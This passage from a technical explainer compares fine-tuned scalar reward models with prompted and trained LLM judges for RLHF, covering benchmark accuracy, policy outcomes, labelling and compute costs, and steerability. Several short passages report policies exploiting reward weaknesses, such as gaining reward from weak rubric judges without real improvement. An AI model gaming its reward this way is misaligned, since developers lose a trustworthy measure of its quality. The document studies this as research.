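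Results for other trained judges are less consistent. J1-Llama-70B scores 82.7 on RM-Bench but only 60.0 on JudgeBench. RationaleRM, trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B, scores higher on both, with 87.1 and 82.0. OpenRS scores 91.1 and 86.4 with an untrained judge of the same size, although it uses a later version of the model and can leave pairs undecided. Newer trained judges have therefore overcome much of the problem that Huang and colleagues found, but at this size training has no clear advantage over a good prompt.

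### Does a better score lead to a better policy?

Frick and colleagues tested this by training nine policies that differed only in the reward model used to train them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine fine-tuned reward models scored them all. Each reward model's top choice became the preferred response in a pair. The rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn lower rank, with the same ranks drawn for every reward model. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

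| Reward model that chose the pairs | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The top policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no improvement, although Frick and colleagues had chosen them partly for their high scores on the original RewardBench. Among these nine, a higher RewardBench score tended to go with a *worse* policy.

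A reward model's accuracy on individual PPE votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score, with a correlation of 0.77. How well the reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the PPE data from best to worst barely predicted that score. A reward model can rank chatbots correctly overall because its errors on individual responses average out, but DPO trains on individual responses. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy, and Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

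With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95. The researchers also compared many possible predictors, and the best of many tends to look better than it is. All nine rewards were fine-tuned reward models, so the experiment can't show whether a prompted judge with the same accuracy would train an equally good policy.

### A better ranker that trained worse models

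Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared the two types directly when looking for an inexpensive way to label responses from 30 language models for *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The prompted judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, graded each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and scored 74.4 on RewardBench 2. The fine-tuned reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1. But in early experiments, models trained on its labels were significantly worse, so the team chose the prompted judge.

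That result shows that a lead of about ten points on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee a better policy. The paper gives no figures or explanation for it, and the two labellers differ greatly in size, so we can't conclude that prompted judges train better policies in general.

Their main experiments suggest why. They kept the prompts the same and varied how they picked the two responses to compare. They then trained a policy (with DPO) and a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's gain is an average over tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

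| How they picked the pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two responses that both look strong (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A pair that may differ greatly in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-32B's response over Qwen3-0.6B's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The dataset that produced the best policy also produced the worst reward model. Its preferred response always comes from the larger of two models, which gives DPO a strong contrast to learn from. However, a reward model trained on responses from only those two models may learn to recognise the larger one's writing rather than what makes an answer good. Much of the policy's gain came from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

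Both models learned less from pairs of strong responses than from random pairs. The two responses in the strong pairs averaged 4.86 and 4.58 on the judge's five-point scale, so there was little difference to learn from. Comparing the two best draft answers to every question would therefore be a poor use of the router company's staff time. Some comparisons should include an answer that is clearly worse.

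### What a tied reward teaches

GRPO can't pick pairs with a large gap in this way, because it compares whatever responses the policy generates. If a judge gives many of those responses the same score, the policy has less to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The six equal rewards form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so 53.6% of the pairs are tied.

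The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.26, which gives these values for the update:

| Responses | Reward | Value in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| One | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| One | 0 | −2.56 |

Training makes the six tied responses more likely and the other two less likely. To see what it teaches about any two responses, subtract their values:

$$A_i - A_j = \frac{r_i - r_j}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

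If the rewards are equal, the difference is zero. One of the six responses might explain the router's reset more clearly, but training pushes all six up with the same strength. It teaches the policy to prefer these six to the two worse responses, but not which of the six is best.

A judge can avoid ties by giving finer scores, but this helps only if the small differences reflect quality. Dividing by the standard deviation can make small gaps count as much as large ones, so rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 produce exactly the same update values as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Weng and colleagues therefore multiplied the differences from the mean by a constant instead. In a test run, the policy improved faster and reached a higher peak.

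They also measured how much of the signal was noise. They took 100 prompts with requirements that code can check, fixed 16 responses to each, and had the judge score every group ten times. Without code tests, a response's update value changed sign between runs 18.6% of the time, so training would have made the same response more likely in some runs and less likely in others. Adding the code tests reduced this to 11.8% and raised the share of runs in which the top response met every checkable requirement from 48.0% to 69.5%. A scalar reward model avoids this noise because it normally gives the same response the same score every time, though that score can be consistently wrong.

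### Which judge protocols trained better policies?

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies. Two policies, two judges and four tests gave 16 comparisons for each change of protocol. They also measured ties and the judge's accuracy in eight settings, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the correct answer.

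| Change to the protocol | Reward ties | Judge's accuracy | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Fewer in 8 of 8 settings | Mixed | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Judge all criteria in one call instead of separately | More in 7 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 | Better in only 6 of 16 |
| Write the explanation after the verdict instead of before | No consistent change | Best of three options in 5 of 8 | Best or joint best of three in 12 of 16 |

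Grading from 0 to 10 is the clearest case of a judge becoming less accurate but more useful for training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, grading made the verdicts less accurate in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores probably gave GRPO enough additional differences in reward to outweigh the extra errors.

Judging all the criteria at once made the smaller judge more lenient, especially towards criteria near the start of the list. Writing an explanation before the verdict may also mislead a weak judge, because a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the verdict. Putting the explanation after the verdict helped the 3-billion-parameter judge most. Giving no explanation was best or joint best in only three of the 16 comparisons.

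The evidence for each of these choices is modest. Switching from true-or-false verdicts to grades changed the policies' scores by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If grading made no difference, it would still score higher in at least ten of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time. The policies were tiny by current standards, and a language model scored them. However, the comparison between grades and true-or-false verdicts keeps the judge the same and changes its computation very little.

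The same study found larger gains from using a judge to choose among finished responses. Both judges in this test, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, selected responses that beat a single unselected response in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points when choosing among four responses to 17.2 when choosing among forty. Ties among lower-ranked responses do no harm when the judge only has to pick the best one.

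### Scalar and prompted rewards in the same training run

Jia and colleagues trained the same in-house 235-billion-parameter policy with a scalar reward model and with OpenRS. For OpenRS, they picked one response at random from each group and compared the others with it, rather than comparing every pair. With eight responses and each comparison made in both orders, this takes 14 judgments instead of 56.

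Across five benchmarks, the policy trained with the scalar model averaged 68.4 and the one trained with OpenRS averaged 71.3. A policy trained with a version of OpenRS that scored responses one at a time averaged 69.4, so most of the gain came from comparing responses directly. The full OpenRS policy beat the scalar policy by 10.6 points on JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges writing, but by only about one point on average across the other four benchmarks. It scored a point lower on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding.

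Ties were also far more common in training than on the benchmarks, because responses from one policy resemble each other more than benchmark responses do. The same judge left 6% to 20% of benchmark pairs undecided, compared with about 30% of pairs at the start of training and 45% by step 70.

Weng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions, and WritingBench tests writing, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

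| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall grade | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall grade and code tests | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The full combination beats the scalar model by 5.7 points on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from instruction following. On writing, the lead is 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between repeated runs. A plain prompted judge that gives only an overall grade raised the writing score to just 53.2, well below the scalar model's 58.7. Choosing the full combination over the scalar model would therefore have helped a company a lot if its answers must meet exact requirements, but little if it cares mainly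 about good prose.

The full reward also improved three other policies, by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks. It did not noticeably damage reasoning in the two policies tested on mathematics and science, where the largest drop on any of three tests was 0.7 points.

Both training comparisons hold the policy, training prompts and settings fixed, but not the amount of computation used to produce the reward. Weng and colleagues' judge has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and it judges every criterion separately, using rubrics that GPT-5 wrote in advance. The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters and scores each response once. None of these studies compares a scalar model with a prompted judge of the same size that uses the same computation per judgment, so they can't show which approach makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

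Evidence from people is also scarce. Weng and colleagues ran a blinded comparison of model outputs with three non-expert annotators, but they describe it as a check too small to settle what people prefer. Frick and colleagues' experiment had thousands of human voters, but none of its rewards came from a prompted judge.

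## What does each cost to build and run, and how do developers combine them?

The Skywork model processed each response only once, unlike the judge that Weng and colleagues used, but its developers first had to assemble millions of labelled pairs. To compare their costs, a developer has to separate the fixed cost (labels, training and maintenance) from the cost of each judgment.

### What labels cost

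Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs \$1 or more, sometimes above \$10, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. Simple classification is cheaper because preference labels take longer, as annotators have to read two whole responses and sometimes check facts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a GPT-5.2 label cost 0.1 cents.

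Developers often buy human labels from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as costing about \$500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers tend to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions. The labeled responses should also come from a recent version of the policy, so labels become less useful if a team can't use them promptly.

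Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference pairs under a fixed budget. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one type or the other, first by imitation and then with DPO. They priced a human pair at \$1.30. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. That cost included writing the conversation and both responses, as well as labelling them. At those prices, \$100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

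Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at \$13,000 (10,000 pairs), where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three base models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Splitting \$13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

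These results probably overstate the value of synthetic data somewhat, because gpt-oss-20b, the language model that judged the responses, may have similar biases to the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. The judge's choices matched those of two human annotators on 66% to 78% of comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Because the experiment trained policies directly, it doesn't show how many labels a reward model needs. But the early plateau fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while labels from language models are consistent but biased. More labels average out noise but don't remove a shared bias.

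The computation for training a reward model costs far less than the human labels. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 10,000 pairs of 1,000-token responses, that is about $10^{18}$ operations, or less than an hour on one modern data-centre chip. The labels for the same run would cost \$13,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' price. Developers also pay for failed attempts, and Lambert estimates that working out a whole post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times the computation of its last few runs.

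A prompted judge also has fixed costs, though they are usually smaller. For *RankBuffer* (2026), before training began, a language model used seven ranked responses to each query to write a rubric of three to five weighted criteria. If each rubric cost one cent, rubrics for 10,000 queries would cost \$100.

### The cost of one training run

A GRPO run with 1,000 steps, 128 prompts per step, and eight responses per prompt needs 1,000 × 128 × 8 = 1,024,000 scores. NVIDIA used the same batch size to train the judge described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

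A scalar model that processes 1,000 tokens for each response processes about 1 billion tokens and generates none. A judge that checks eight criteria separately makes 8.2 million calls. If each call has 1,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it processes 12.3 billion tokens and generates 1.6 billion.

The costs below are illustrative and based on assumed prices: \$0.10 per million tokens for the scalar model and, for the judge, which is a larger model, \$0.20 per million tokens read and \$1.00 per million written.

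| Reward | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 1.0 million | 1.0 billion | 0 | \$102 |
| Judge, eight criteria in one call | 1.0 million | 2.0 billion | 0.4 billion | \$819 |
| Judge, one call per criterion | 8.2 million | 12.3 billion | 1.6 billion | \$4,096 |
| The same, with 64 demonstrations | 8.2 million | 326.9 billion | 1.6 billion | \$67,011 |

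The second row is based on an assumed combined call that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 400. In the last row, 64 demonstrations of 600 tokens each add 38,400 tokens to every call, and reading them costs fifteen times as much as the rest of the call. Shorter examples cost less. In Song and colleagues' study of school mathematics answers, a prompt with 64 graded examples averaged about 26,000 characters, or very roughly 6,500 tokens.

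Caching removes most of this cost if every call to the judge begins with the same demonstrations, because the server can process them once and reuse the result. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the total falls from \$67,011 to about \$10,400. Caching saves less if the demonstrations change with each prompt, as in the Skywork labelling pipeline, because only the 64 calls about that prompt's eight responses share them.

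### When does a trained model pay for itself?

A trained reward model costs more to build but less to run. It becomes the cheaper choice after

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_j - c_s}$$

judgments, where $F$ is its extra fixed cost, $c_j$ is the judge's cost per response and $c_s$ is the scalar model's. With one call per criterion and no demonstrations, the judge costs \$0.0040 per response and the scalar model \$0.0001, so each response scored by the scalar model saves \$0.0039.

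| Extra fixed cost | Break-even responses | Training runs of this size |
|---|---|---|
| \$100 (10,000 labels from a language model) | 26,000 | 0.03 |
| \$13,000 (10,000 human labels) | 3.3 million | 3.3 |
| \$500,000 (a vendor contract) | 128 million | 125 |

If a language model supplied the labels, the trained reward model would recover its cost in the first 3% of one run. This helps explain why early developers of RLAIF trained reward models on a judge's labels instead of calling the judge throughout the run. But the formula assumes that both rewards are equally good.

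Changing the specification raises the break-even point. If a developer updates the reward $k$ times and each update costs $U$ more for the trained model than for the judge, the trained model is cheaper only when

$$n(c_j - c_s) > F + kU$$

Suppose the router company answers 10,000 questions a day and uses a reward to pick the best of four drafts for each. It needs 14.6 million scores a year, so a scalar model would save about \$57,000 in running costs. After paying \$13,000 for the first 10,000 labels, the company could cover sixteen updates a year if each took 2,000 new labels, but only three if each required relabelling everything. A company still deciding what it wants would do better with a judge, and could train a reward model once its rules stop changing.

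Changing a judge's prompt also creates work, because scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates slides and interactive lessons, has a rule that the team rescores every baseline whenever the reward changes. A developer can rerun only the changed criterion if the judge scores each one in a separate call, but has to rerun the whole rubric if the judge reads it all in one call.

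### Smaller judges

Many developers cut the cost by using a smaller judge or having it write less. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) does both by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts and having the smaller model check all the criteria in a single pass. However, checking several criteria in one call can make a judge less accurate.

The hidden-state classifier that Xie and colleagues built for their small rubric judges generates no text. They trained one on Qwen3-1.7B using GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 responses, which cost about \$2.43. In their tests on fixed responses, a classifier of this size had a macro-F1 of 0.835, close to the 8-billion-parameter version's 0.864.

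The small classifier was then used as the reward in a GRPO run on science questions and compared with Qwen3-8B, which wrote out its verdicts.

| Reward | Time spent judging | Length of the run | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, classifier | 2.3 hours | 8.9 hours | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 25.0 hours | 11.2 hours | 0.594 |

The written verdicts took 10.7 times as much judging time but made the run only 1.26 times as long, because many judgments ran in parallel and the policy still had to write its responses and update its weights. Dropping the written verdicts would cut the judging bill by close to the full factor for a developer who pays by the token, but would help much less if the developer mainly wants faster experiments. Judging can slow training more in larger systems. *AgentOmnia* (2026), on training models to carry out long tasks with tools, names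 reward computation by language models as a main limit on training speed.

The classifier's better policy score may partly reflect how the policies were graded. GPT-4o both supplied the classifier's training labels and graded the final policies, so the grading may have favoured the reward trained to imitate it. In a blind check, people preferred the classifier-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained on written verdicts. Classifiers built on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also trained worse policies (0.588 and 0.506) despite being slightly more accurate. Xie and colleagues suggest that these classifiers scored too many responses near the extremes, which gave GRPO fewer differences to learn from.

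The classifier also lost accuracy on unfamiliar material. Its macro-F1 fell to 0.741 on responses from two other families of language models. A version trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. A company that changes its policy model or its subject may therefore need new labels, though at \$2.43 they are inexpensive.

Training a small judge can matter more than letting it reason. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges with 4 billion parameters to train policies of the same size, then rated the policies on an Elo scale. When the judge gave only an answer, the best policy reached 961 with a trained judge and 476 with an off-the-shelf one. When a trained judge reasoned first, the policy peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 that an off-the-shelf reasoning judge produced at that step.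 The best policy here therefore came from a judge that takes less compute to run because it doesn't reason, although that judge had to be trained first.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a developer can safely give up. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies trained with weak judges kept gaining reward without a matching gain in scores from a panel of three frontier judges. Both could be right if the errors are of different kinds, because random errors tend to average out over many responses, while a policy can learn to exploit consistent errors.

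### Turning a judge into programs

A developer can also have a language model write programs that judge responses, then run them without calling the model again. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 Python functions based on ten general rubrics. One function scores logical coherence. It compares the vocabulary of different parts of a response to detect drift, and deducts points for contradictions or a cut-off ending.

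To judge a pair, each program scores both responses and votes for the higher-scoring one, or abstains if the gap between the scores is below a threshold. The researchers used 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds and pick the most accurate programs. A statistical model then weights the votes according to how the programs agree and disagree with one another.

On five preference datasets, the programs averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They matched a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge and ran 47 times as fast. Sending only the uncertain pairs to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 raised accuracy to 82.2% and was more than twice as fast as using Olmo 3 for every pair.

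Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with labels from either GPT-4 or the programs.

| Dataset and labels | Labelling cost | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | \$364 | 97.2 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus, programs | \$7 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | \$296 | 90.2 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM, programs | \$6 | 82.8 | 61.6 |

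Using the program labels lowered scores by five to seven points on the original datasets but raised them by about four on RewardBench. But all four models did poorly on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50, so the gain is weak evidence of how programs would compare as labellers for a strong reward model. The \$7 also leaves out the 500 labelled pairs, which would cost \$650 at \$1.30 each.

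Programs are easy to inspect and edit. After Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove bonuses for bullet points and numbered lists, adding rich formatting changed the verdict in 13.7% of cases, down from 23.1%. But the richly formatted response won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%, so the edit made the verdicts more consistent without removing the formatting bias.

For the router company, a program could check an answer's length and look for the words "erase" and "password". A language model or a person would still need to check whether the reset instructions were right for the customer's router, because a program couldn't easily do that.

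### What developers report using

Developers generally use programs to check results wherever they can be tested. JetBrains trained its coding model Mellum 2 only on tasks that a program could check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team avoided a separate reward model because its noise could dominate the training signal. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes more than 10,000 software engineering environments in which tests check whether the policy's code fixes a real problem.

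DeepSeek has stopped using scalar reward models for open-ended tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human annotations. It also doesn't have to train a separate judge. However, a model that grades its own work may miss its own mistakes, and Lambert notes that language models tend to prefer their own responses.

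Zhipu kept trained reward models and combined them with rules and generative judges. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter generative judge on human preferences, including HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena votes, and some synthetic safety data. The judge generates an analysis of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. NVIDIA chose this design because earlier studies had found that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones.

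NVIDIA uses a lot of compute for each judgment. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of the same kind compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Eight responses would require 28 comparisons per prompt, or 3.6 million over the example run above, and a very large model would write out its reasoning for each one. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards for length and gives a bonus to good, concise answers.

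Human labels therefore remain in use despite their price. Lambert reports that companies often see their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models is not public. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

When developers apply both rules and a judge to the same task, they have to decide how much each counts. CogEvol's slide reward gives a weight of 0.6 to a model that looks at the slide and 0.4 to rules about its geometry, such as whether elements overlap. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which covers models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, combines a rubric judge and code checks at 9:1 and describes the code checks as an objective anchor. Both scores go up to 25. If the ratio is a weighting of the two scores, passing the code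 check adds 2.5 points, while one extra mark out of five on every part of the rubric adds 4.5. A wrong prediction that the judge rates highly could then outscore a correct one. Weng and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their fixed formula, which has no special handling for severe disagreement between its parts.

AgentOmnia instead uses information attached to each task to decide whether to apply rules, a rubric or both. If a rule fails to run, a language model judges the result. This avoids penalising a good response because of a broken check, though the model may apply a different standard from the rule.

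Developers also have to combine rewards across tasks. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 kinds of task at once, including mathematics, code, chat and safety. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on one kind at a time severely damaged performance on others. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that mixed training was more stable than NVIDIA's earlier staged training and made policies less likely to exploit the reward.

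DeepSeek keeps the tasks separate for longer by training a specialist model for each domain with that domain's own rewards, then merging more than ten of them through distillation. The final model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. Distillation needs no reward, but DeepSeek still has to choose how much weight to give each specialist.

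## How easily can each be redirected to a new preference?

Suppose the router company opens a second support line for network engineers, who want full explanations and already know that a factory reset erases their settings. The company's old reward would rank many answers wrongly for these users. The company could label new pairs and retrain its reward model, or rewrite its judge's prompt. It could also use a model already trained to adjust its scores to whatever criteria or examples it is given.

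The three routes differ in steerability, which is how closely the change in a reward matches the intended direction and amount when its specification changes. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this. If customers and engineers prefer opposite answers to the same questions, a reward that ignores the specification is right about only one group on each question. Its accuracy across the two groups is therefore exactly 50%, however well it predicts customers' preferences.

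### Following a description of a user

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which the right answer depends on the user. The test has 288 artificial users, each combining one of 18 sets of values with one of 16 sets of style preferences. The values came from real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. The style preferences covered length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

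For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote two answers that leaned towards opposite sides of an issue from a survey, such as whether God is important in one's life. It then rewrote the answers in different styles. With 288 users, four kinds of style and six ways of pairing the answers, there are 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons.

A user's full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style, and only a few mattered for any one question. With the full profile, the best of six models picked the right answer about 75% of the time, up from 42% with no profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%.

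That 25-point gap probably overstates the harm from irrelevant details. Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when it saw just the relevant statements, and the main test used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Still, the models often failed to use the details they needed, even though the full profile always contained them. The company would therefore do better to give its judge only the preferences relevant to the question.

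Four of the six models were prompted judges, and two were Skywork scalar models that read the profile as extra text. Statements about values helped the judges more, while the scalar models did better with style. Asking for reasoning first raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by five to six points when the profile included values, but it didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.1-8B. One user had said that God was not important in their life but also valued traditional norms for children. GPT-4.1-mini chose the answer that affirmed faith when it gave a verdict immediately, but chose the one that acknowledged secular alternatives when it reasoned first.

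With no profile, the models tended to favour secular values, and most favoured long, formal answers. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The full profile had more statements about values than about style, but this doesn't explain the result, because Ghate and colleagues found the same tendency with four statements of each kind.

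If a prompt tells a judge to "be brief" and "mention every risk" but sets no priority, neither choice is wrong when the two conflict. The judge may favour brevity unless the company writes that warnings come first.

### Training a judge to follow written criteria

Developers can further train a general instruction-following language model to follow instructions about scoring. Yu, Zeng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B in *RewardAnything* (2025). They wrote 200 principles, such as a preference for clear language without jargon, and used 150 of them in training. Each of about 4,000 training examples had a principle, a prompt and several responses, with scores and a ranking that four language models had agreed on. They used GRPO to train the model to reproduce those scores and rankings.

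They tested it on the other 50 principles. Ten language models had tried to follow each principle. The test has 1,002 rankings of the models' responses, and two human annotators both accepted each ranking.

| Reward | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Three scalar reward models | 63.0 to 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything-8B, trained from Qwen3-8B | 81.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 |

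After training, a small judge scored almost as well as GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that set the reference rankings. However, the test measures general quality as well as steerability. A version of the judge that never saw any principles, in training or in use, still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly. Reading the principle therefore added about 14 points on this test, and the scalar models' scores don't show that they could follow a principle.

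Yu and colleagues also used their judge to train a policy. They wrote one principle, which was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing harmless requests. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using this principle and 2,000 prompts but no preference labels. The new policy refused harmless requests slightly less often than one trained with a Skywork scalar model, and more of its refusals included an alternative. They also found that principles work better if they include priorities and clear rules, which fits the *EVALUESTEER* result on conflicts.

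In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained judges that accept any written rubric and return an explanation with a score, a choice between two responses, or a true-or-false verdict. They picked 20,000 varied examples from more than 4 million public ones and used DeepSeek-R1 to generate reasoning and a verdict for each. They removed the examples with wrong verdicts, which left about 14,000, and then those that a small model always got right, which left about 4,000.

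With the larger set, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 72.4 to 81.4 on RM-Bench and from 82.7 to 88.8 on RewardBench. These gains show that R3 is a better general judge, but they are little evidence of how easily it can be redirected, because its "rubric" for comparing two responses was a template stating only that one or the other was better, with no criteria. FeedbackBench tests this more directly because each item has its own description of what earns each grade from 1 to 5. There, R3 raised Qwen3-8B's rank correlation with the reference grades only from 0.67 to 0.71. Prometheus 2, an older judge that did much worse on most other tests, reached 0.79.

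R3 and RewardAnything got different results when they trained such a judge by imitation. In R3, imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning took about 8 GPU-hours with a fine-tuning method that needs little compute. Reinforcement learning took about 112 GPU-hours and scored only 0.3 points higher on RM-Bench. In RewardAnything, imitation lowered accuracy to 62.3%, from 71.3% for the untrained model. The training data probably explain the difference, because RewardAnything's examples contained scores and rankings but no reasoning. Removing the reasoning from R3's examples lowered its RM-Bench score from 83.5 to 71.2.

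### Training a reward model to read examples

A rubric doesn't help if the company can recognise a good answer for engineers but can't describe it. Hong and colleagues designed their in-context reward model, ICRM, to read labelled pairs instead. Its input starts with the demonstrations, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The new prompt and a single response to score come next, with no written instructions.

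ICRM was trained from the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had no earlier training on human preferences. Training took 512 updates of 128 examples each, or about 65,000 examples in all. Each example came with up to 16 demonstrations from the same preference dataset.

ICRM's linear head outputs two numbers for each response where a scalar model's outputs one. The utility $u$ measures how good the response is by the standard in the demonstrations, and $s$ measures confidence. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected one $l$, ICRM combines them as

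$$\mu = \sigma(u_w - u_l), \qquad \tau = \text{softplus}(s_w) + \text{softplus}(s_l) + 1$$

where $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$ turns any number into a positive one. The first formula is the usual Bradley-Terry probability. The second says how sure the model is of that probability.

Together they define a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is $z$, the probability that the label favours $w$:

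$$z \sim \text{Beta}(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau)$$

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every probability is equally likely. Each vote for the response adds one to the first number, and each vote against adds one to the second. Starting from Beta(1, 1), seven votes for and three against give Beta(8, 4). The distribution has mean $\mu$ and gets narrower as $\tau$ increases. With $\mu$ at 0.73, for example, the standard deviation is 0.22 if $\tau$ is 3 and 0.08 if $\tau$ is 30.

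### Why the confidence stays finite

The training loss for a pair with $N$ demonstrations is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}[\ln z] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau)\ \|\ \text{Beta}(1,1)\big)$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the observed label a high probability. It equals $\psi(\tau) - \psi(\mu\tau)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The second term penalizes moving away from the flat distribution. It shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, and $\lambda$ sets its overall strength.

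The best values of $\mu$ and $\tau$ have an exact formula. Apart from a constant, the two terms combine into one KL divergence:

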